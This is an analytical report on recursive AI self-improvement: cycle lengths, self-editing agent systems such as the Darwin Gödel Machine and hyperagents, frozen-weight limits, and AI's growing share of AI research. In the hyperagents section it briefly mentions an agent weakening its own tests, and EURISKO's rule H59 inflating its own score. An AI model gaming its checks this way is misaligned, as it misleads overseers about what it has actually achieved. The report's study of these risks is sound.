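The loops in AI development differ widely in length. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that training a leading model takes about three months, while fine-tuning and similar improvements take much less time. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but may need about a year to print as many AI chips as already exist. New factories take years to build. Ord's examples range from seconds, for designing a better scaffold, to decades, for replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique used to print the finest patterns on today's chips.

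A company can't avoid the slow loops by running only the fast ones, because each fast loop changes only a small part of what makes a system good at research. Ord expects the fast loops to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same. Experiments also set a minimum cycle length when each depends on the last. For example, ten two-day tests in a row take twenty days, however many researchers there are.

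Davidson and colleagues expect progress in the faster loops to shorten the slower ones, for example by producing quicker ways to build factories. They guess that effective compute could eventually double in a day or so, about a hundred times as fast as in recent years. As evidence that chip production might grow this fast, they note that a population of fruit flies, and so its total brainpower, can double within days. They acknowledge that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a chip can, so the comparison is weak evidence about factories. Even at this speed, growth would not reach infinity in a finite time if cycles could get no shorter.

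Training is the part of the cycle that researchers have modelled in most detail. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that make each new generation quicker to train. Ord notes that growth would be singular if AI systems could do this forever and fast enough, but that Eth and Davidson don't suggest they could. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow progress. In its central case, software efficiency has to double five times before software research becomes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to become twice as fast, training must also take half as long. A company can halve training time by using one more doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation, instead of a better model. Each doubling of the pace then needs six doublings of efficiency instead of five,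 so it takes about 20 per cent longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, two are needed.

Retraining matters more if full automation arrives suddenly, before anyone has shortened the training runs. One of Forethought's simple simulations starts with software progress about ten times as fast as today. In it, software becomes infinitely efficient after five months without retraining, ten months with retraining if the first training run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if that run lasts 100 days.

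Both calculations still reach infinity because neither sets a minimum length for a training run. The first calculation keeps halving the training time, and the simulation applies better algorithms to a training run that never stops. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could cause much longer delays if developers can't keep splitting the work among parallel chips.

### How much a minimum matters

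A minimum cycle length rules out growth that becomes infinite in a finite time, but it may make little practical difference. Davidson and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before reaching physical limits. Suppose that every cycle doubles efficiency, the first takes three months, and each is 10 per cent shorter than the last until they reach the minimum. A trillionfold gain would then take 40 cycles.

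| Shortest possible cycle | Time to a trillionfold gain |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 2.5 years |
| One week | 2.6 years |
| One month | 4.1 years |
| Three months | 10 years |

Only the first row describes singular growth, but a minimum cycle length of one week delays the trillionfold gain by less than two months. The size of the minimum therefore matters much more than whether there is one.

If each cycle takes at least a week or a month, growth goes through the phases Ord considers plausible. It accelerates while the cycles get shorter, becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and then levels off near a ceiling. With the one-week minimum, efficiency grows about 16-fold a year at the start and doubles every week by the end. Ord says several things could set the ceiling far below the best possible intelligence, including gaps in the training data and limits on what neural networks or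 silicon chips can do.

Growth can be dangerous without accelerating. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and had no further effect, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning. Data on past growth can't show whether growth is singular, because that depends on what happens at every higher level of $A$, and returns could weaken or strengthen later. Li and colleagues prove a related result for a model in which ideas arrive at random: if the acceleration might be arbitrarily slight, no fixed number of observations can reliably distinguish it from steady exponential growth.

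### What A should measure

The results so far assume that $A$ has an agreed measure, which is true of efficiency but not yet of intelligence. Many researchers measure intelligence by scores on collections of tasks, while the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. If one system needed a thousand times as much training data as another to reach the same scores, the two would be equally intelligent judged by their scores, but the first would be much less intelligent by Chollet's definition.

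Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still have to choose a scale. As with chess ratings, growth that accelerates on one scale can be steady on another, but whether growth is singular depends less on the scale. If $A$ passes every finite level before year ten, so does its natural logarithm, though much more slowly. When $A$ reaches a million, its natural logarithm is only about 14. Ord calls two measures *similar* if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. If growth is singular on one measure, it is also singular on any similar measure.

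Whether growth becomes infinite can depend on which of two dissimilar measures is used. Suppose an AI agent fails at 10 per cent of its tasks, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a year. The average number of tasks per failure is 10 at first, 20 after five years, 100 after nine, and infinite at year ten. That curve has a singularity, but over the same period the success rate rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 per cent. Ord compares such cases to *coordinate singularities* in physics, where a quantity becomes infinite only because of how it is measured. The early mathematics of black holes had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was not real.

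Efficiency might also be a poor guide to general intelligence. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ord notes that even with unlimited effective compute, today's methods might not produce a system that excels at work with no clear way to score the results.

Ord has a similar concern about the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a system can complete with a given reliability. A system with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas. An infinite horizon also wouldn't necessarily shorten a cycle, because the horizon doesn't measure how quickly the system works.

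## AI agents that rewrite the software around a fixed model

Rewriting an agent's scaffold is one of the fast loops that Ord expects to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Several research groups have built such loops since 2023. The best-known, the Darwin Gödel Machine, bears most directly on whether the improver has to change, because its experiments included a version in which the agent doing the editing stayed the same.

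### From STOP to agents that edit themselves

In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer. It starts with a program that uses a language model to improve other programs, and runs that program on its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, explain that STOP judges each new version by the quality of the solutions it produces. Suppose version A improves ten test programs to an average score of 60, then rewrites itself as version B, which improves the same ten to 65. Because B scores higher, it writes version C. The language model's weights stay the same throughout.

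Gödel Agent (2024) is a single program that both solves tasks and edits itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it edits itself by monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program while it runs.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that in both designs, skill at the test tasks isn't always the skill that self-modification requires. A program that gets better at scheduling deliveries, for example, may be no better at editing code. They therefore built a system whose test task is programming, so an agent that does better on the test should also be better at editing itself.

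### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on test results instead of the original Gödel machine's proofs. It starts with one simple coding agent, which has a frozen language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. An archive stores this agent and every working descendant. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
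2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and describes one improvement in the style of a bug report.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents sometimes get a further, larger test.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

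The choice of parent is random, but it favours agents that score well and have few working children. If an agent solves a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With ten working children, its weight falls to about 0.045, close to that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of its tasks. Weak agents therefore keep some chance of selection, in case a change that doesn't help at first makes a better one possible later. The best agent in the main run had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

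### What the agents gained

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet making the edits. SWE-bench consists of real problems that users reported in Python projects, and Polyglot of programming exercises in several languages. The best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on Polyglot.

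The Polyglot score of 38.0 per cent came from the same 50 tasks the system had used to compare agents. On the full benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7 per cent, up from 14.2 for the starting agent. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so part of the best agent's gain on the 50 tasks was probably specific to them. The SWE-bench score may be inflated for the same reason. But much of the improvement was real, because the agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which played no part in its development.

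The improvements were fairly ordinary. The starting agent could view or replace only whole files, while its descendants could work on particular lines and phrases. They also made several attempts at each task and used a language model to pick the best one.

The same scaffold helped some models much more than others. Zhang, Hu and colleagues took the best SWE-bench agent and changed only the model inside it.

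| Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |

The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well. Its scaffold had evolved with o3-mini solving the tasks, and it raised the score by only a little over one point when either Claude model replaced o3-mini.

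### The run with a fixed editor

In the main system, a parent $p$ edits its own code to make a child $c$. In the control run, the starting agent $g_0$ makes every edit, whichever agent's code it is working on:

$$c = p.\text{modify}(p) \qquad \text{or} \qquad c = g_0.\text{modify}(p)$$

The control run still had an archive, the same rule for choosing parents, and 80 iterations. Its agents could get better at programming, but none of them took over the editing. In the terms used here, the control has a fixed improver, while the main system rewrites part of its own.

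Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried two other ways of choosing parents. One always used the highest-scoring agent, and the other kept no archive and always used the latest working agent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed editor | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

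The version with a fixed editor still made about 60 per cent of the full system's gain on each benchmark. Most of that gain came early, and progress then tapered off. Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that self-improvement is essential for continued progress.

The share of edits that worked supports them. In the full SWE-bench run, 51.3 per cent of the new agents could still edit code (about 41 of 80), compared with 32.5 per cent in the control run (26 of 80). This suggests that the later agents were better editors than the first one. Liu and colleagues warn that a series of better agents doesn't show that the process producing them has improved, but this share measures the editing itself.

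The comparison rests on few runs and, on Polyglot, few tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3. The control scored far lower, at 28.0 per cent, but we don't know how much its score would vary between runs. The gap between 38 and 28 per cent is only five tasks out of 50. On SWE-bench, the gap is 22 tasks, with 100 out of 200 solved against 78, but it comes from one run of each version.

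The full SWE-bench run also had a larger budget: it cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the control cost about $10,000. Both had 80 iterations, but the better agents were generally more expensive to run. For $22,000, someone could have run the control twice and kept the better result, or continued it for much longer. The control's progress had tapered off, so more iterations might not have helped much, but nobody has tried.

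The main limitation for our question is that the fixed editor was also a poor one, which could change a file only by rewriting all of it. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of an editor that keeps changing from the benefit of a decent editor. A better control would let the final agent, or a good coding agent designed by people, make every edit from the start. If that version also reached 50 per cent, a single upgrade to the editor would have been enough.

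The main system couldn't rewrite all of its improver either. The step in which o1 chose an improvement stayed fixed, as did the archive and the rule for choosing parents. On both benchmarks, removing the archive lowered scores more than freezing the editor did, and always choosing the best agent as the parent lowered them nearly as much as freezing the editor. So the gain depended at least as much on the archive, which people designed and the agents couldn't change, as on the agents' ability to rewrite the editor.

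Finally, the experiment doesn't show acceleration. The system got further in 80 steps with a rewritten editor, but we can't tell from this whether the steps were getting more productive or whether another 80 would have added anything.

### Making the editing procedure editable

Later systems change some of the parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parent agents by estimating how productive their descendants will be, rather than by the agents' own scores. Its designers made this change, not its agents. Live-SWE-agent creates its own tools while working on a task.

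Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hyperagents* that the fixed step that chooses each improvement limits the Darwin Gödel Machine, and that the machine's design works only when the test task resembles self-editing, as programming does. Adding a second agent to improve the editor doesn't solve this, because the second agent would also be fixed, and so would a third agent added to improve the second.

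They solve this by putting both jobs into one program that can edit all of itself. A *task agent* does the work, and a *meta agent* changes the code of both. At the start, the task agent makes a single call to a language model. The meta agent receives the code, the results of past tests and the number of iterations left, and may change any part of the code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups this system with Gödel Agent because both can edit their own procedure for making edits.

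On Polyglot, the hyperagents gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Letting the agents rewrite the step that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed therefore didn't produce a clear advantage in programming, although the hyperagents also started without a design tailored to programming. They did much better than earlier self-improving systems at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for training robots, including on test tasks that the system had not used during development. The meta agents also gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track each version's performance.

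Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether these better improvers would help with a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They took hyperagents that had developed on paper reviews and robot rewards, and had them produce agents to do the grading. These hyperagents still produced better graders. When the researchers separated the hyperagents' two parts, nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. In a further experiment, improvements from one setting added to those from continued self-improvement in another.

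This is close to the comparison that Luo and colleagues want for robots, in which an improver learns from one set of problems and then has to do better on new ones. It is stronger evidence than the Darwin Gödel Machine's control run that the improver itself got better, because the old and new tasks have little in common except that both require improving an agent.

These results are still only evidence of a limited improvement. A programmer could have supplied a memory and a record of past scores at the start, and an agent can benefit from adding them only once. The agents would have to keep finding changes of similar value for progress to accelerate. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

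All these systems also leave important parts of the process alone.

| System | What it can rewrite | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The program that improves programs | Weights, and the outside tests that judge the results |
| Gödel Agent | Its own code, including the code that makes edits | Weights |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's tools and way of working | Weights, the choice of improvement, the archive and selection rule, and the benchmark |
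| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Weights, the tasks and scoring, and the selection rule in the main experiments |

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran preliminary experiments on letting the system improve its selection rule. Letting it rewrite the scoring would be riskier, because it might be easier for an agent to weaken its own tests than to improve. EURISKO's rule H59 similarly inflated its own score.

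### What frozen weights imply

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Bob Suh and Ryan Fortin of the company OnCorps ask whether frozen weights limit how much such agents can improve. Their result, which they call a "stationarity dichotomy", is that an agent's gains must eventually shrink if the set of changes it can reach stays fixed, but might continue if that set grows.

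Their mathematics is simple. Suppose the quality of an agent's work, $V$, can't exceed 1. Let $z_0$ be its first draft and $\eta_t$ the average gain in round $t$ of revision. The gains can't add up to more than the room that was left at the start:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le 1 - V(z_0)$$

If the maximum score is 1 and the first draft scores 0.6, later gains can total at most 0.4. At most four rounds can add 0.1 or more, and the gains must approach zero. If every round instead adds at least some fixed amount, quality eventually passes any ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proved both statements and had a computer check the proofs.

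The application to AI agents depends on two assumptions made without proof. The first is that an agent can enlarge the set of changes available to it by rewriting its scaffold while its weights stay the same. For example, it might write a script for running tests separately, then use it to check changes that it previously could not check. The second is that the weights impose a ceiling that no scaffold can overcome. If both are true, an agent with frozen weights might improve quickly for some time but would eventually level off.

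The ceiling forces the gains to shrink, whether or not the set of possible changes is fixed. Without a ceiling, a fixed set of changes might be enough for endless progress. A mathematician can keep proving new theorems with the same rules of inference, and Haase thought a discovery program could do much the same. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest assumption to defend is that a fixed maximum exists.

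Under the dichotomy, escaping the ceiling requires each gain to stay above some fixed amount. But there is a possibility between its two halves, because gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum. Ord's slow example of singular growth had gains like these. Shrinking gains are therefore not enough to show that an agent is approaching a limit, especially on a benchmark, where the score can't exceed 100 per cent however capable the agent becomes.

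The Darwin Gödel Machine gives some support to the idea that a scaffold's achievements depend on the model's weights, since the same scaffold added four times as many points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as with o3-mini. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite another experiment, in which a language model designed its own improvement process as it went. This worked better than more structured methods with a strong model, but worse with a medium one. Neither result shows that any particular model has a final ceiling, or where it would be.

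### Do the gains shrink in practice?

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also measured what happens when agents repeatedly revise their work. They gave an agent four rounds to fix each of 55 problems from a smaller version of SWE-bench, using two Claude models and three kinds of feedback. They ran each combination five times on every problem, for 1,650 runs.

After each round, they recorded how much the agent had improved on its best score so far, where a score of 1 means every test passes. With the stronger model, Sonnet, the average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then to 0.029. With the weaker model, Haiku, it fell from 0.097 to 0.036 and then to 0.033.

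These numbers fit the theory but also fit other explanations. Once an agent had solved a problem, the run stopped and the remaining rounds counted as zero gain, so the average would fall even if nothing limited the agent. The problems still unsolved were also harder. And since the agents couldn't rewrite their scaffolds, the experiment couldn't test whether doing so would have kept the gains from shrinking.

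The choice of model made a much bigger difference. Sonnet passed all the tests on 71 to 75 per cent of the problems, compared with 29 to 38 per cent for Haiku. The experiment detected no difference between kinds of feedback, but it was too small to rule one out.

The second set of data covered 401 sessions in which programmers at a software company used AI for real work. In 70 per cent of the sessions with more than one saved set of changes, the amount of changed code fell as the session went on. On average, each set of changes was about 77 per cent as large as the one before.

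But people did much the same before they had AI tools. In 9,395 earlier sessions, each set of changes was about 86 per cent as large as the previous one. Without this human baseline, the 401 sessions would have looked like good evidence for a ceiling. Programmers often make the main changes first and then tidy up, so the decline doesn't show that the agents had run out of things they could do. The amount of changed code is also a poor measure of progress, since a programmer may spend an afternoon finding the one line that matters.

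Another result bears on the growth models in which AI workers multiply without getting any better. The 1,650 runs comprised 30 attempts at each of 55 problems, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also scored each problem by the majority result of its 30 attempts. On 23 problems most attempts failed, and on at least one they all did. The majority result was therefore a failure on 42 per cent of problems, compared with an average of about 36 per cent for a single attempt, though the difference could be due to chance.

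Choosing the best attempt would work better than voting, if someone could recognise which attempt was best. But a problem that no copy can solve needs a different kind of worker. All 30 attempts came from two models made by the same company, so it is uncertain whether a more varied group would do better.

### The experiment that would separate the explanations

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to settle whether a scaffold can extend what a frozen model can reach, but they haven't run it. The model would stay the same while the scaffold became more powerful. The agent would start with no tools, then be able to run tests, then also search code, and finally also write new tools and keep them for later rounds. To avoid the main flaws in the earlier data, every agent would work on the same problems and complete every round, even after finding a solution.

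They would measure the gain in each round and also the *coverage*, which is the share of problems that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. Coverage matters because a higher score on one attempt doesn't by itself show that the scaffold has extended the range of problems the agent can solve. When the Darwin Gödel Machine went from 20 to 50 per cent, it may have learned to solve problems that the starting agent could never have solved, or it may have learned to solve reliably what the starting agent would have solved once in twenty tries.

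If the hypothesis is right, coverage should level off for each of the first three scaffolds, and the level should be higher whenever new tools extend what the agent can do. Only the agent that writes its own tools could raise that level during a run. If coverage were the same for all four scaffolds, the new tools would only have made the agent faster or more reliable.

Someone could run a smaller version with the published code of the Darwin Gödel Machine, giving the starting agent and the final agent a hundred attempts each at the same problems. Even the full experiment would not settle the question of an explosion, because it would only show whether a few additions to a scaffold let an agent solve problems it otherwise couldn't. An explosion would need a long series of additions, each making the next easier to find.

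### Does a system have to represent itself?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give a different explanation for why self-improvement tends to stall. They think a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it has a sufficiently complete model of its own workings.

They start from an idea John von Neumann had in the late 1940s. He noted that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things have evolved into more complex forms. He suggested that above some threshold of complexity, machines can also make things more complex than themselves, and he designed a machine that could reproduce itself using a description of itself on a tape. One part built a new machine from the description, another copied the tape, and a third controlled the process. Later generations would inherit a random change to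 the tape if it did no harm to these parts.

A result by the logician Stephen Kleene implies that a program can have access to its own full source code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use it to construct a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates what happens, and writes a modified successor. They conjecture that sustained self-improvement must begin with a program of this kind.

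They prove a narrower claim about any system that can make every possible edit to its own code and still make more edits afterward. To make an edit that changes nothing, such a system must output its whole code, so it must be able to produce a full description of itself. A finite program can't contain an exact copy of itself as one of its parts, since the part would be shorter than the whole, so the system must store the description in a form that another part can expand.

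The theorem assumes that the system works out its edits itself, instead of changing at random, and that nothing outside it supplies a copy of its code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang accept that the conclusion fails if either assumption is dropped.

The second assumption doesn't hold for the agents in this section. A Darwin Gödel Machine agent can read the files that contain its code. The computer supplies this copy, so the agent doesn't need to carry a description of itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang reply that such a system still depends on outside support. That is true, but every program needs a computer to run, and needing a file system would hardly slow an intelligence explosion.

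The theorem is also about being able to make *every* edit, while improvement requires only enough good ones. The hyperagents improved their ability to produce new agents without access to the weights of the models they used. A system that builds a separate successor needs to understand how to build it, but the successor may work quite differently from the system itself. Solomonoff's artificial researchers could make computing cheaper without knowing anything about their own design.

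Random change is also a problem for the broader argument. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang place it below the threshold, where they expect systems to degenerate, but they also say that random changes to von Neumann's machine can lead to more complex machines if some versions survive and reproduce better than others. For this to work, the machine has to carry a description of itself, but it doesn't need to understand the description or use it to choose improvements.

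The evidence on current models is mixed. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang review studies in which models could partly predict their own behaviour and estimate whether they would answer correctly. Other studies found that a model's reports about itself were no more accurate than what an outsider could infer by watching it. Models that revise their own answers without outside feedback often stop improving them after a few rounds, and sometimes make them worse.

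This could be because they don't understand themselves well enough, but outside tests may be a simpler remedy. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents made progress because such tests showed which changes had worked. These results fit a weaker version of the argument better, since the hyperagents became better improvers partly by keeping records of their past performance, which are a crude kind of self-knowledge.

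## What AI systems change when they do AI research

The self-editing agents all changed the software around a model that somebody else had trained. An AI company can also change the model, its training data, its training procedure, and how people and programs divide up the research. AI systems now do part of this work at the leading companies, but they change some parts of the process far more than others.

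### An architecture from 2017

The network architecture has changed less than any other layer. Leading language models have been transformers of some kind since Google researchers introduced the design in 2017, even as they have become far more capable. Developers have refined the design in that time, though *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) describes 2022 to 2024 as a period when companies mostly just scaled up. Bolder changes followed, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's more compact way for the network to store what it has read, but the resulting models are still transformers.

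In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to work out which changes had made training more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small transformers with and without later refinements, and compared them with an LSTM, a type of network common in language research before the transformer. They then extended the trends to the computing budgets of leading models in 2023.

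| Change | Gain in efficiency by 2023 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Tadepalli's lowest estimate of the returns to research came from an earlier version of this study, whose total was about twice as large.

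These results seem to conflict with the view of Genewein and colleagues that many small changes produced most of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested some of these small changes by removing four refinements made since 2017, and the transformer became less efficient by about the same factor at every size they tried. This is good evidence about those four refinements, but the 352-fold figure is much less certain because their largest network had only 29 million weights and they had to extrapolate very far beyond it.

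The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, and to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the advantage at about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017 and several hundred-fold by 2023. This growth did not require another new design, because computing budgets were growing about fourfold a year and each increase widened the gap between the transformer and the LSTM.

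This makes the pace of progress depend on the starting point. For example, consider a series of ever larger transformers that use *mixture of experts*, a refinement in which only part of the network handles each word. Their efficiency seems to rise by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no progress when compared with an ordinary transformer, because they are always about twice as efficient as that.

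AI can improve rapidly for nine years without a new architecture, at least while computing power is also growing rapidly. In an explosion driven only by software, computing power would not grow, so the transformer's advantage would stop growing too. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new architectures, and that the best ones might look unimpressive, or even worse than existing designs, in small tests. That would be a serious problem for a million AI researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips, because they could run few large tests.

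Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small. Companies probably compare each new model with one at most a year old, and computing power doesn't grow enough in that time to inflate the measured gain much. In one of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 units of computation, and matching it with 2025 methods would have taken 10 units, so the gain appears to be a factor of 3.3. If the company instead tests its new methods at the previous year's scale, 1 unit achieves what would have taken 2.5 units with the old methods, a gain of 2.5.

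The returns to research, $r$, are proportional to the logarithm of this gain, so the correction in the example lowers $r$ by about a quarter. This would reduce an $r$ of 1.2 to 0.91, which is below the threshold for an explosion. The numbers are illustrative, but most published estimates of $r$ are close enough to 1 that a correction of this size could matter.

### Better data and more reinforcement learning

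If the architecture stays the same, the gains have to come from elsewhere. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the gains from better data with those from better recipes for building and training models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The recipes included new training settings as well as changes to the network, so architecture probably accounts for only part of the gain from recipes.

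This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding, since the comparison begins after the transformer had replaced the LSTM. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* combines the two findings and suggests that most software progress may have come from better data and from scaling up a handful of changes.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the model was unimportant. Very large training runs can become unstable or run out of memory, and much architecture research has aimed to prevent this. Without that research, companies might not have been able to use all the computing power they bought. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models, which can absorb more poor text without harm.

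Data work may suit automated researchers well. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements were of a kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different data and seeing which does best. Such a loop could keep the same architecture and training recipe for a long time, though the improver would still change whenever a model trained on the better data took over the search. The supply of useful data could become a limit, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this would slow an explosion without stopping it.

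Pretraining also accounts for less of AI progress than it used to. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had about the same *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that progress sped up around the time companies began using much more reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length before answering. One of the four measures showed no acceleration. It gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

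To develop reasoning models, human researchers made a large change to the training procedure but kept the transformer. The recent measurements should mainly show whether AI systems can make changes of that kind.

### How much of the research AI does

AI has advanced furthest in writing code. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026.

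Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Chan and colleagues, who cite the estimate, describe this as work that AI completed with only high-level supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends on how well those models can judge who led it. The increase is more informative than the 26 per cent figure itself, provided the models applied the same standard throughout.

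Even if we knew AI's share of the work accurately, we wouldn't know how much faster the research was going. If AI did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. At 50 per cent it would be twice as fast, and at 90 per cent ten times. Early automation could therefore look disappointing even if the last stages would have a huge effect. The calculation leaves out the extra experiments that a company might run because AI had made them cheap.

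In September 2026, OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. Chan and colleagues conclude from it that OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of the daily cost of the median researcher's coding agents, which rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

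Spending is an input, and researchers can spend a lot on agents without learning much. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* quotes OpenAI making this point about similar figures. The share of research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold over six months, but OpenAI cautioned that such numbers "do not measure research progress on their own".

METR measures what models can do by their time horizon, which here means the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Import AI (2026) puts the horizons of leading models at about 30 seconds in 2022, four minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, six hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. In November 2026, METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

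These estimates become very imprecise near the top of the range, because METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't. The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR (2026) treated certain runs. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, R&D World reported. METR didn't regard any of its figures for Sol as robust.

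A small METR experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), comes closer to measuring what a new model adds to research. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

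The experiment replaces one part of the improver with its successor and keeps the task fixed, so it resembles the comparisons that Luo and colleagues want for robots, although people still did part of the work. It was a pilot with a single task that had an obvious measure of success. It's harder to say how much a new model helps someone who doesn't yet know which problem to work on.

### Carrying out known methods

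Most of the examples that companies give apply existing methods. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that its model Mythos had got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days. Willison quotes the company as saying that moving to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers months. Claude wrote or adapted nearly all the *kernels*, the small programs that run a network's calculations on a particular chip. This can make the next cycle cheaper or faster, but Claude was making an existing model run on different hardware.

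*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* (The Decoder) describes a more direct case of one model producing another. After a short prompt, Sol found training configurations, chose the chips and ran the script for Luna's later stages of training. Engineers used to do this job, but running a training script is much easier than inventing a better one. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI said that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Google's later Gemini 4 Argon was also below Google's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research, according to its model card, which FutureSearch cites.

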